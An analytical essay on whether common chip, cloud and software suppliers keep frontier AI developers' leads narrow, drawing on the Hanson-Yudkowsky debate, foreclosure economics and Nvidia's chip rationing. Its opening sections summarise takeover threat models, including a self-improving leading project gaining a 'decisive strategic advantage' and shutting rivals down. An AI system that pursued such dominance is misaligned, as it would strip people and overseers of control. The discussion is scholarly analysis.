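# Common chip, cloud and software suppliers as equalizers among AI developers

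## The inputs that AI developers buy from the same suppliers

The companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, depend on a few suppliers. Most of them train on processors that Nvidia designs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of those processors, as well as the chips that Nvidia's main rivals design. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the data-centre capacity. Almost every developer writes its models in one of two free software packages. Several of these suppliers own shares in the developers they sell to, and some train models that compete with their customers' models.

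A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. Its lead is how far its best model is ahead of another developer's, usually given in months. So far, the top developers have stayed within months of each other, though many writers on AI once expected a single project to pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. One proposed reason, the shared-supplier explanation, is that they all buy the same chips, cloud capacity and software, so none can get tools the others lack. If this is right, narrow leads depend partly on the willingness of a few companies to sell to everyone, and a supplier (or a government with power over one) could end them by favoring one developer.

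### What earlier writers expected

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky thought a local jump, taking weeks or even hours, was likely, while Hanson expected growth to spread across many projects. Much of their disagreement was about trade.

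Yudkowsky argued that AI projects would have little to sell each other. In 2008, AI projects did not buy ready-made knowledge for their programs. Two programs that each saw an apple for the first time would store what they learned in incompatible formats, and their designs differed so much that each project found it easier to do its own learning. He concluded that improvements would stay with the project that made them and compound there.

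Hanson answered a few days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that new technologies arrive in many styles and then converge on a standard form, after which competitors work on small variations and anyone who keeps an unusual standard is marginalized. He added that academics neglect compatibility because they are rewarded for papers, while commercial software makers put much more effort into it. He expected loners who started from scratch to lose to groups that shared enough standards to exchange improvements. Yudkowsky's comments under the post turned to how much knowledge a new mind should start with, and the two never settled the question of trade.

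The question is still not settled. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, sided with Hanson because researchers now routinely reuse one neural network's internal representations in another. Commenters objected that developers mostly train new models from scratch, and that merging two language models works only if both share the same early training. Frontier developers rarely build on one another's trained models, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted, but they use the same software and the same few kinds of chip, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

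Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed more about physical inputs than the tone of their debate suggests. Both thought that dependence on outside suppliers would slow an AI project, but they disagreed about how long a project would need those suppliers. Yudkowsky gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext. However good Engelbart's software became, he would still have had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company. This tied his fortunes to those of his trade partners, and because he could not improve the hardware himself, his gains could compound only through the steps he performed in-house. Yudkowsky worried about projects that "swallow" their own supply chain, because races between such projects become unstable even when everyone starts level. Hanson reposted an older essay, "Dreams of Autarky", and replied that futurists habitually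 imagine far more self-sufficiency than ever comes about.

The most useful thing in the exchange for present purposes is a list. Early in the debate Hanson set out fifteen factors that decide how far the best firm in a contest outruns the rest. Several of them narrow the gap:

- firms that need inputs from each other, so that a winner's gains are partly its suppliers' gains
- shared standards, which make it easier to use whatever leaks out of a rival's work
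- firms that own big shares in each other, though Hanson thought this might also make them more tolerant of a wide gap

But the first two factors on the list widen the gap between competitors. Competitors with unequal resources perform unequally, and when past wins help bring further wins, their resources become more unequal. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Today's AI industry has nearly all of these features, including both those that narrow the gap and those that widen it, so common supply alone cannot determine whether the gap shrinks or grows.

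In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the standard term for what a runaway leader in AI might gain, a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for a reading group, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whether a project gets one depends on its lead over the next project and on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human level. Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, including the fission bomb and missiles with several warheads, and found that the second superpower to develop each one trailed the first by between one and sixty months.

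He then showed how a gap of that ordinary size could be enough. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of its own improving, and three more to reach a vastly superhuman system. A rival that starts six months behind reaches the self-improving stage in month fifteen, three months after the leader has finished, and by then the leader may have shut it down. So a lead of a few months is reassuring only while progress continues at roughly its present pace.

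Bostrom expected followers to copy the leader's ideas, and he compared this to a headwind on the leading cyclist. He added that a leader might move to a more advanced technical platform, where its discoveries would be of no use to those left on the old one. He treated hardware as something a project could buy. *Superintelligence 6*, the summary of his chapter on the speed of the transition, notes that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by purchasing more of it. On his account, twice the money buys twice the computers in the short term, and cloud services spare a project the wait for delivery. The shared-supplier explanation relies on the same open market in computing power, which lets a laggard buy what the leader has, but that market also lets a leader with a breakthrough scale it up at once.

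Miles Brundage, in *Superintelligence review*, quoted Hanson's objection that intelligence means being good at many separate mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no obvious way for one project to outpace everybody else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a section to Grace's summary, argued that a small group with a valuable technology usually sells or leases it, because it earns more when more people use it. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world while keeping the technology private.

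By 2019, the common view among people who expected gradual progress was that growth would be spread among many projects through "a combination of trade and technology stealing", as Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrased it in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that one project could still win decisively. A simple argument for his conclusion is that if progress comes mainly from computing power, and computing power is for sale, the richest project can buy the most and keep extending its lead for as long as its money lasts.

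### From the lithography machine to the trained model

The supply chain behind a frontier model has seven layers before the developer. The number of companies able to do the work at each layer varies considerably.

| Layer | What it provides | Suppliers at the leading edge |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with light | ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the finest patterns require |
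| Foundry | Manufacture of chips to other companies' designs | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory into one unit | Mainly TSMC, whose process goes by the name CoWoS; also Intel and specialist assemblers |
| Chip design | Accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI | Nvidia and AMD with their GPUs, Google with its TPU, Amazon with its Trainium; Huawei in China |
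| Cloud | Rented accelerators in working data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle; "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out accelerators |
| Framework | Software in which researchers write and train models | PyTorch and JAX, both free |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the details of its training run. Meta trained the model on the H100, a GPU (a general-purpose programmable accelerator) that Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured, using ASML's machines to print the design onto silicon wafers. Making a wafer takes months, so a buyer who wants more chips next month depends on wafers that someone ordered months earlier.

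Processors used for training need fast memory close by, because training moves huge quantities of numbers in and out of memory and the arithmetic units stand idle if the numbers arrive late. TSMC therefore mounted each H100 processor on a slice of densely wired silicon with five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it. A shortage of memory or of capacity for this packaging delays finished accelerators just as a shortage of processors does.

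Meta then installed the chips in its own data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead rented most of their capacity from cloud companies, rather than buying chips directly from the designer. Meta's researchers wrote the model in PyTorch. Beneath PyTorch, small programs called kernels carried out each operation on the chip, mostly through CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming software.

Google has brought more of this chain in-house than any other frontier developer. It designs its own accelerators with Broadcom, runs them in its own cloud and maintains JAX. Yet it still needs a foundry, and it buys memory from the same few makers as everyone else. Every frontier developer still depends on outside companies for the bottom layers of the chain, which have the fewest suppliers. By Yudkowsky's test, shared suppliers still limit how far one developer can pull ahead, though they constrain some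 developers more than others.

### What the explanation has to claim

Buying from the same suppliers keeps leads among AI developers narrow only if every frontier developer can buy, at similar prices, at the same time, and in the amounts it wants. Any one of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. The further claim that leads would have been wider without common suppliers is harder to test, because developers also read the same papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products.

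It is easiest to check whether every developer can buy, because refusals usually become public. A government can forbid a sale, a contract can give one customer exclusive rights, or a supplier can decline to sell. More subtly, a supplier can keep selling to a developer but on worse terms. Economists call both refusal and worse terms "foreclosure" when the purpose is to benefit another buyer or the supplier's own business.

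The prices developers pay are harder to see. A developer that buys Nvidia's accelerators pays Nvidia's profit margin, while Google pays no such margin on the chips it designs for itself. A cloud company that invests in a developer may get much of the money back as payment for computing, which leaves the real price unclear to outsiders. Price differences matter because developers spend most of their large budgets on computing. A 20% discount buys 25% more chips for the same money.

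Delivery timing matters more in AI than in most industries because developers lead one another by only months. If a supplier delivered a new generation of accelerators to one developer two quarters before the others, it would give that developer an advantage about as long as those leads, even if it sold to all of them at the same price.

That leaves the amount. Training time is roughly the number of arithmetic operations a run needs, divided by the number of chips times the speed that each one sustains:

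training time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip)

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, each of which sustained around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that works out at some 67 days. Now take a rival with the same H100s, bought on the same day at the same price, but only a quarter as many. Its run would last about 268 days. It would finish more than six months later, though its supplier had treated both buyers exactly alike. (In practice the rival would probably train a smaller model, and the gap would show up in quality instead of in the calendar.)

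Developers can have equal access to a supplier without getting equal quantities. A supplier that sells to everyone may still sell ten times as much to the richest developer, which is the "resource variance" that comes first on Hanson's list. In a shortage, a supplier that does not raise its price enough to bring demand down to supply has to decide how many accelerators each buyer gets, and even a rich developer can get fewer than it wants.

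The value of having more chips depends on how quickly the returns to computing power diminish. Each further improvement in a model of a given design has tended to require a multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one. A developer with twice the chips therefore gets a model that is much less than twice as good, which helps poorer rivals stay close. But developers also use chips to run experiments and to serve customers, whose fees fund the next order of chips. A developer that is ahead in training, experiments and serving customers can turn a modest difference in one year's chip allocation into a larger one the next year, even while every supplier keeps selling to everyone.

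## When a supplier gains by serving everyone and when by favoring one buyer

Companies that supply AI developers will keep serving all of them only while that is more profitable than favoring one. American courts long assumed that favoring one would pay more. In 1912, the Supreme Court ruled that a group of railroads had acted illegally by keeping competitors off the bridge they owned across the Mississippi at St. Louis. Lawyers concluded from the case that the owner of a bottleneck has a reason to take over the businesses that depend on it.

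In the 1970s Robert Bork and Richard Posner, legal scholars of the Chicago School, disputed that lesson. Applied to chips, their argument is that people will pay only so much for AI services, which leaves a single sum of profit above cost. A chip monopolist can already take all of that profit through its chip prices. It gains nothing more by choosing who sells the services, and it may lose profit, because a second developer might reach customers the first cannot or have lower costs.

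Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, accept that there is only one profit to take but argue that a monopolist often cannot collect it. Their argument builds on Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*. Rey and Tirole compare the monopolist to a patent owner. The first company to license the patent will pay a lot if few others get a license. But once that company has paid, the owner can earn more by licensing its competitors too. Companies foresee this and offer little from the start. The owner would like to promise to limit the number of licenses, but companies have no reason to believe it when it negotiates each contract in private.

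### Two developers and one chip supplier

Suppose a monopolist sells chips to two AI developers. Chips cost nothing to make, each chip lets a developer sell one unit of AI service, and the developers have no other costs. If developer *i* sells q_i units and its competitor sells q_j, developer *i* gets a price of

P_i = 100 − q_i − g × q_j

The number g measures how closely the two products compete. At g = 0 they are unrelated, and at g = 1 customers regard them as identical. The supplier makes each developer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a number of chips for a lump sum, so it can charge all that the developer expects to earn.

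When g = 1, customers will pay at most 2,500 in total, for 50 units at a price of 50. If both contracts are public, the supplier sells each developer 25 chips for 1,250 and collects the full 2,500. This is the Chicago result, and the supplier does not have to exclude either developer.

If contracts are secret and the second developer has already paid 1,250 for its 25 chips, the supplier can offer the first developer 37.5 chips instead of 25. The price of AI services then falls to 37.5, the first developer earns about 1,406, and the supplier charges it that full amount, a gain of 156. The second developer's 25 units now bring in only 937.5, so it has overpaid by 312.5. Anticipating this, it will not pay 1,250. The supplier stops gaining from secret offers of extra chips only when each developer has 33.3 chips, and it then collects only 2,222 in total.

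By the same reasoning, each developer gets 100/(2 + g) chips for any g, and the supplier collects 2 × (100/(2 + g))². If the supplier instead signs an exclusive contract with one developer, it cannot oversell and collects 2,500 whatever g is.

| Chips available | How closely products compete | Serving both developers | Serving one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | g = 1 | 2,222 | 2,500 |
| Unlimited | g = 0.5 | 3,200 | 2,500 |
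| 40 | g = 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 40 | g = 0.5 | 2,800 | 2,400 |

With unlimited chips, an exclusive deal is profitable for the supplier only if g is above about 0.83. Below that, the supplier loses more from the customers it gives up than it gains by not overselling. The supplier therefore has the strongest motive to exclude buyers when developers' models are hard to tell apart, which is also when their leads over one another are small.

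Overselling gets worse as the number of developers grows. With five developers and g = 1, serving all of them brings in only 1,389. At g = 0.7, serving all five brings in 2,170, compared with 2,500 for serving one and 2,743 for serving two, so the supplier would do best by favoring two buyers.

Laboratory evidence partly supports this theory. Rey and Tirole describe an experiment by Martin and colleagues (2001) in which people played a supplier and two buyers. Total output stayed close to the monopoly level when offers were public or when the supplier had merged with a buyer. When offers were secret, output was often higher. The buyers differed widely in their guesses about the offer their competitor had received.

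A supplier can also restrain itself without excluding anyone, for instance by building a reputation for restraint over years of repeated dealing. A law that requires equal terms for all buyers works too, but it leaves developers with fewer chips and makes their customers pay more. In the example, it lets the supplier sell 25 chips to each developer and collect 2,500.

### What a shortage changes

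AI developers have often wanted more chips than suppliers could make. In this model, such a shortage removes the supplier's motive to sell to only one developer. Suppose everyone knows that the supplier has only 40 chips. Buyers then have no reason to fear overselling, so an exclusive contract isn't needed to prevent it. If the developers' products are identical (g = 1), the supplier collects 2,400 whether it splits the chips or sells them all to one developer. If the products differ at all, it earns more by splitting the chips.

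However, the model gives the supplier all the bargaining power. Hart and Tirole also analyzed a case they call "scarce supplies", in which buyers bargain and keep part of the profit. During a shortage, a buyer and a supplier then gain by merging, because the merged company can use the scarce goods itself and keep the profit that outside buyers would have made on them. They found that larger suppliers have more reason to merge. So a shortage may give a supplier less reason to exclude buyers, but it may also lead a developer to buy a supplier or at least reserve its output.

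Developers can also create inequality among themselves. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) models identical companies that buy capacity in an efficient auction and then compete for customers. The companies all end up the same size when capacity is scarce enough, but when it is plentiful, one buys far more than it uses and leaves the rest idle, which keeps prices up for everyone. The paper compares this to De Beers, which bought up uncut diamonds to support the price of cut ones. If real developers behaved this way, the end of a chip shortage could make their shares less equal.

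Competition for scarce inputs can be costly even when no company hoards them. In the model in *Competitive foreclosure* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2017), companies bid up the price of inputs partly to keep them from competitors. A developer that outbids another for chips may therefore be paying both to use them and to keep them from its rival.

### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that the supplier does not care how many customers it has left. A real supplier would worry about depending on one, because a sole buyer can push the price down after the supplier has paid for new factories or designs. With g = 1, exclusivity earns the supplier 278 more than serving both developers, but that advantage disappears if the favored developer can keep an eighth of the 2,500 for itself while two competing developers could keep nothing. Rey and Tirole discuss a model by Gilles Chemla in which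 a supplier keeps several buyers to avoid depending on one, and invests more because it has them.

Owning shares in its customers also changes a supplier's incentives. If it owned half of the second developer, it would bear half of the 312.5 loss from the secret sale, which would exactly cancel its gain, though a smaller secret sale would still be profitable. Stakes in developers can therefore make a supplier less willing to make sales that harm those developers, but also give it a reason to limit what it sells to their competitors, since it shares in the profits those competitors would take away.

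Some developers can also get chips elsewhere or design their own. Suppose that at g = 1 each developer could do so at a cost of 20 per chip. By Rey and Tirole's formulas, the supplier then collects 1,133 from serving both and 1,200 from an exclusive contract, so it gains only 67 from exclusivity. How much an alternative source protects developers depends on the input. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, while the three largest cloud companies together hold 63% of their market. The monopoly assumption therefore fits accelerators much better than cloud services.

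Fear of exclusion alone can drive customers to other suppliers. In 1995 the American telephone company AT&T decided to split off its equipment business, which became Lucent. The regional telephone companies bought much of their equipment from AT&T and were about to compete with it for callers. According to Rey and Tirole, they might have switched to makers such as Siemens or Northern Telecom if AT&T had kept the equipment business. The split made sense if those lost sales would have cost AT&T more than it could gain by favoring its own telephone service. A chip supplier faces the same problem when its customers can afford to start their own chip programs, since a program started as a backup can end up replacing the supplier.

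The most serious omission is a supplier that trains its own models. If outside chips still cost 20 each and the supplier merges with the first developer, its best plan is to give its own developer 40 chips and sell the other developer 20, at 20 each. The merged company earns 2,000, compared with the 1,678 the two companies earned in total when separate. The outside developer's profit falls from 544 to 400, and its share of output drops from a half to a third. It still buys all its chips from the supplier, at a price no higher than anyone else would charge, and no seller has refused it.

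Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applied this reasoning to quality. His model concerns AI companies that sell access to their models to app makers while offering apps of their own, but a cloud company that trains models faces a similar choice. Giving competitors slower or less reliable service wins customers for the supplier's own product, but the supplier loses fees when competitors leave. If a supplier earns 10 on each customer a competitor serves and 40 on each customer it serves itself, worse service pays when more than a quarter of the customers the competitor loses switch to the supplier. In Besanson's model, the gap in quality widens as the supplier's own profit margin rises, and narrows when the supplier charges more for access or competitors can easily go elsewhere. He modeled a single dominant supplier, so his results fit best where a customer has built its product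 around one supplier's technology.

### Raising rivals' costs and cheapening complements

A developer can gain by raising a competitor's costs, even if the competitor stays in business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) mainly compares this strategy with predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss in the hope that its competitors will quit first. Raising a competitor's costs is less risky. The competitor cuts its output, so the attacker can immediately raise its price or take more of the market, and it doesn't need a large cash reserve to survive a price war. One of the paper's examples is a dispute between two American retailers, in which Broadway-Hale allegedly persuaded suppliers not to sell to Klor's. Persuading suppliers to charge a competitor more is a milder version of the same tactic.

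In the chip example, if both developers get chips at no cost and g = 1, each earns 1,111 before paying the supplier any lump sum. If one has to pay 20 a chip, the other earns 1,600, so raising its rival's cost this way is worth up to 489 to it. A tactic can be profitable even if it also raises the attacker's own costs. Salop and Scheffman's test is whether it raises the price the attacker can get by more than it raises the attacker's average cost. A developer that reserves scarce memory chips years in advance might pass this test without intending any harm, because its order makes memory more expensive for everyone who has not reserved any.

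The best-known argument for serving everyone comes from the software business. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software company co-founder, gave the advice "Commoditize your complements." Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and gasoline. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. A company therefore gains if its complements become commodities, near-identical products that many competitors sell at close to cost.

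His clearest case is the IBM PC. Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but deliberately kept the license non-exclusive. Other companies copied the PC, Microsoft sold them the same system, and competition drove down the price of computers. Each computer needed an operating system, and Microsoft collected the profit. For a chip company, AI models are a complement to its chips. On this reasoning it should want many developers competing hard, and Nvidia says it does not pick winners among them.

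Whether a supplier gains from more competition among developers depends on how it charges, which is why Spolsky's rule and the worked example seem to contradict each other. In the example, the supplier makes secret lump-sum deals, and more competition leaves it with less. Suppose it instead posts one price per chip for everyone. At g = 1 its best price is 50. A single developer would add its own markup and buy only 25 chips, so the supplier would earn 1,250. It would earn 1,667 with two developers and 2,083 with five, because competition shrinks the markup and customers buy more. AI suppliers both post public prices, which gives them a reason to want more developers, and negotiate large deals in private, which gives them a reason to want fewer.

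Spolsky also acknowledged that such theories can easily explain too much. After suggesting a strategic reason for Netscape to release its browser's code, he admitted that its managers probably did not know what they were doing. He also described how Sun, which made its money selling computers, promoted software that made different companies' computers interchangeable. The fact that a supplier would gain from a policy is therefore weak evidence that the supplier will follow it.

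### Signs of favoritism

Outsiders rarely see a supplier's motives, but favoritism can leave four kinds of evidence:

- An exclusivity clause may stop a supplier from selling to other developers, which guards the favored developer against overselling. It may instead stop a developer from buying elsewhere, which protects the supplier's sales. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is the best-known case in AI.
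- Late delivery suggests favoritism if one developer waits longer than others that ordered the same chips at the same time. A long wait for everyone suggests only a shortage.
- Worse terms can include higher prices, slower service or larger deposits. Discounts can have the same effect even when they are open to all, if only one buyer is large enough or growing fast enough to qualify.
- Withheld products leave some developers with last year's chips while a favored one has the newest. Besanson expects this kind of favoritism to last longer than poor service, because competition among sellers of the older product does nothing to close the gap.

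A supplier that wants developers to be interchangeable would publish its prices, avoid exclusive contracts and help newcomers get started. But a supplier may also be generous early on to make customers dependent. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a companion essay to Besanson's model, describes a pattern called "open early / closed late", in which a supplier tightens access once its customers would find it expensive to leave. How a supplier treats developers that have already built everything on its technology is therefore better evidence of its aims than the terms it offers to attract new ones.

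Each of the four signs can have an innocent cause, such as a buyer that costs more to serve or ordered late. Rey and Tirole point out that a supplier might charge outsiders more than its own subsidiary even if the two never compete for customers. Comparing buyers who differ in only one respect helps separate favoritism from these other causes. If a cloud company starts training its own models and then delays chips for a competing developer, but not for a drug company with a similar order, favoritism becomes the more likely explanation.

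Even then, end customers may not be worse off. When U.S. Steel took over a huge supply of cheap iron ore in the early 1900s, it looked like an attempt to deprive its competitors of ore. Mullin and Mullin (1997), whose study Rey and Tirole summarize, looked at the share prices of railroads, the largest buyers of steel, and concluded that the railroads had gained from the deal. The economist Michael Riordan questioned that conclusion, because established railroads might also have profited from higher steel prices if those prices kept new railroads from being built.

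## Nvidia and the rationing of its chips

For most of the time since late 2022, Nvidia has been unable to make enough GPUs to meet demand. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November set off a rush for the H100, and during 2023 many buyers waited most of a year for delivery. Nvidia did not raise its prices enough to end the shortage, so it had to decide who got chips first, which gave it an unusually good chance to favor one developer.

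By early 2024 investors were asking how Nvidia decided which customers got its chips. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered on an earnings call, "We allocate fairly." The large cloud companies, which then brought in about 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, saw its product plans in advance. Huang said they knew roughly when their chips would come and how many they would get. Robison pointed out that Nvidia needed customers to believe him, because a buyer that suspects favoritism may order more chips than it needs in the hope of receiving enough, or may turn to AMD.

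### Huang's rule

Two years later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, put it to Huang that Nvidia deliberately spread scarce chips among small cloud companies to make sure they existed. Huang said the premise was wrong and described a queue:

1. Nvidia and the customer work out a forecast, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build.
2. The customer places a purchase order. Until it does, talking to Nvidia gets it nothing.
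3. Nvidia fills orders first in, first out.
4. If a customer's data centre is not ready, or the customer lacks other parts it needs, Nvidia may serve someone else first to keep its own output moving.

Huang was firmest about price. He said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because that is "a bad business practice", and that it keeps to the price it quotes even if demand "goes through the roof". He also dismissed a well-known story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner happened, but all they had to do was place an order.

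When chips are scarce and Nvidia sells them at a fixed price, the buyers who get them keep the difference between that price and what they would have paid. Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a GPU that a developer would pay $40,000 to have this quarter. An allocation of 10,000 GPUs is then worth $100 million more to the developer than it pays. In an auction, Nvidia would collect that $100 million, the richest developers would take most of the chips, and developers would not depend on Nvidia's goodwill. The fixed price gives poorer developers a better chance of getting chips, which helps keep the leading developers' leads narrow. It also gives Nvidia something valuable to grant or withhold.

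Nvidia can unintentionally reverse the queue when it adjusts deliveries for customers' readiness. Suppose it ships a total of 10,000 GPUs a month to two labs. Lab A orders 30,000, and Lab B orders 30,000 a week later. Then the power connection at A's new data centre comes a month late, and Nvidia sends the first month's chips to B. How long A waits depends on whether Nvidia goes back to A as soon as A is ready or finishes B's order first.

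| What happens | A has its full order | B has its full order |
|---|---|---|
| Both data centres are ready on time | End of month 3 | End of month 6 |
| A is a month late, and Nvidia returns to A once it is ready | End of month 4 | End of month 6 |
| A is a month late, and Nvidia finishes B's order first | End of month 6 | End of month 3 |

In the last case, a one-month delay at a building site gives B the three-month head start that A would have had. Both labs paid the same price, and Nvidia shipped 10,000 GPUs every month. Huang did not tell Patel which of the two Nvidia would do, so under his rule its staff can still choose, and their choice can shift the labs' relative timing by about as many months as separate the top developers.

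Some buyers can also gain an advantage before they order. Later in the interview, while defending chip sales to China, Huang said that Nvidia makes sure American labs are "the first to hear about it" when it has new technology, and that they get the first chance to buy. Buyers who hear first can order first, and filling orders "first in, first out" then preserves the head start Nvidia gave them.

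### Who got the chips

Nvidia does not publish how many GPUs each customer receives, but the research firm Omdia has made estimates. For 2023, Omdia put Meta and Microsoft at about 150,000 H100s each, Google, Amazon and Oracle at about 50,000 each, and CoreWeave at 40,000. For 2024, it estimated that Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI, bought 485,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. Even very rich buyers got very different amounts, but the estimates don't show favoritism, because outsiders don't know how many GPUs each company ordered or when. Google's total is low partly because it trains its models on its own TPUs.

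CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 was about $229 million, roughly 0.04% of Amazon's, yet Omdia estimates that it received four-fifths as many H100s as Amazon. CoreWeave may simply have ordered early and had space ready, since it began as a cryptocurrency miner and already ran large numbers of GPUs. But Nvidia may also have favored it, because Nvidia had bought a stake in CoreWeave that spring and because CoreWeave, unlike Amazon and Google, had no chip of its own to promote.

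Huang denied to Patel that Nvidia favors such companies in the queue, but said that without Nvidia's support CoreWeave would not exist and two other neoclouds, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are. Patel asked how both statements could be true. Huang answered that these companies came to Nvidia with a business plan and expertise, and that Nvidia would invest if they needed money to get started.

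His answer treats money and chips as separate, but under his own rule a neocloud needs money to get chips, because it must place a purchase order and have a data centre ready. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang*, Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unused capacity over seven years, and it also put $700 million into Nscale. A promise like the one to CoreWeave makes it easier for a neocloud to borrow for more GPUs, because Nvidia will pay for some of the capacity if customers don't. Nvidia can therefore help a neocloud get GPUs sooner without changing how it allocates them.

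This support grew, and by October 2026 Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds, according to reporting by The Information cited in Dina's *Huang* (2026). A month earlier, The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* had explained the appeal of neoclouds to Nvidia, whose sales increasingly depended on a handful of buyers, some of which might cut back. Patel put the five largest cloud companies' share of Nvidia's revenue at 60%. Huang replied that most of those chips served the cloud companies' outside customers. He has a fair point about who uses the chips, but the cloud companies still place the orders, and several of them design accelerators that compete with Nvidia's.

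### Fear of punishment

Nvidia's competitors have long said that its customers are afraid to buy from anyone else. Windows Central's *Former AMD boss brands NVIDIA "the GPU cartel"* collected their complaints in February 2024. Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip start-up Groq, said many of the people his company met would deny the meeting if Nvidia heard of it. He said buyers had to pay Nvidia a year in advance and feared their chips would take "a little longer" if they also bought elsewhere. Scott Herkelmen, a former AMD executive, wrote that this happened more often than people expected, and that Nvidia had learned not to put such threats in writing.

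Both men had competed with Nvidia, and neither named a customer whose order had been delayed. (Nvidia later licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross.) But customers may behave as if the threat were real even if Nvidia has never carried it out. The queue is private, and Nvidia judges who is ready, so a customer whose chips arrive late cannot find out why.

Even Nvidia's largest customers seem careful not to surprise Huang. Tom's Hardware, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that Amazon and Google each warn him before they announce news about their own AI chips. Warning a major supplier is ordinary business and may help both sides plan. But Amazon and Google have the best alternatives to Nvidia's chips, so a neocloud that runs entirely on Nvidia's GPUs has more reason to be careful than they do.

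Developers that bought chips from other suppliers do not appear to have suffered for it. Anthropic runs much of its work on Google's and Amazon's accelerators, and Nvidia responded by investing in it. OpenAI signed a large deal with AMD and is designing its own chip. Huang told Patel that he was "not offended by other people using something else". But these developers are such large buyers that losing them would hurt Nvidia, so their experience is weak evidence of how it would treat a small cloud company that tried AMD's chips.

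Competition authorities have looked into the same complaints. French officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and in June 2024 the French competition authority published an opinion that listed supply restrictions and discriminatory behavior among the possible risks from chip suppliers. The authority was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. The US Justice Department took charge of examining Nvidia that same month. Bloomberg reported that officials worried that Nvidia penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively; Nvidia said that it won on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them. In December 2024, China opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had kept the fair-supply promises it made when it bought the networking company Mellanox, and it announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025. By the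 end of 2025, none of these authorities had issued a final ruling on how Nvidia shares out its chips.

### Huang's control and the surplus of 2026

Accounts from late 2026 describe a more personal system than the queue in Huang's interview. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, published that November, reported that Huang had always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among its many cloud customers. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a French summary of it, adds that he has to keep clouds loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's TPUs. If loyalty affects how many chips a cloud gets, order dates and readiness are not the only criteria.

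In October, Huang told a meeting of neocloud executives in Berlin that they charged too little and should make their customers pay upfront. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on people who heard the remarks or were briefed on them, that he then said, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" He may just have wanted to frighten the executives into charging more, but the threat makes sense only if he can redirect chips to a buyer of his choice, which a strict queue would not allow.

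Huang's brief departure also made control of allocation uncertain. He resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over for less than two weeks. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that the board first refused to take him back and then reversed itself, apparently at President Trump's urging. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. Nothing suggests that he asked for anything in return. However, a president who can help choose Nvidia's chief executive may also be able to influence which developers get its chips.

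By then the shortage was easing, at least for some buyers. In late summer, Dina reported, Huang told his finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply by late November. Some cloud companies had begun switching to AMD before Huang resigned, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

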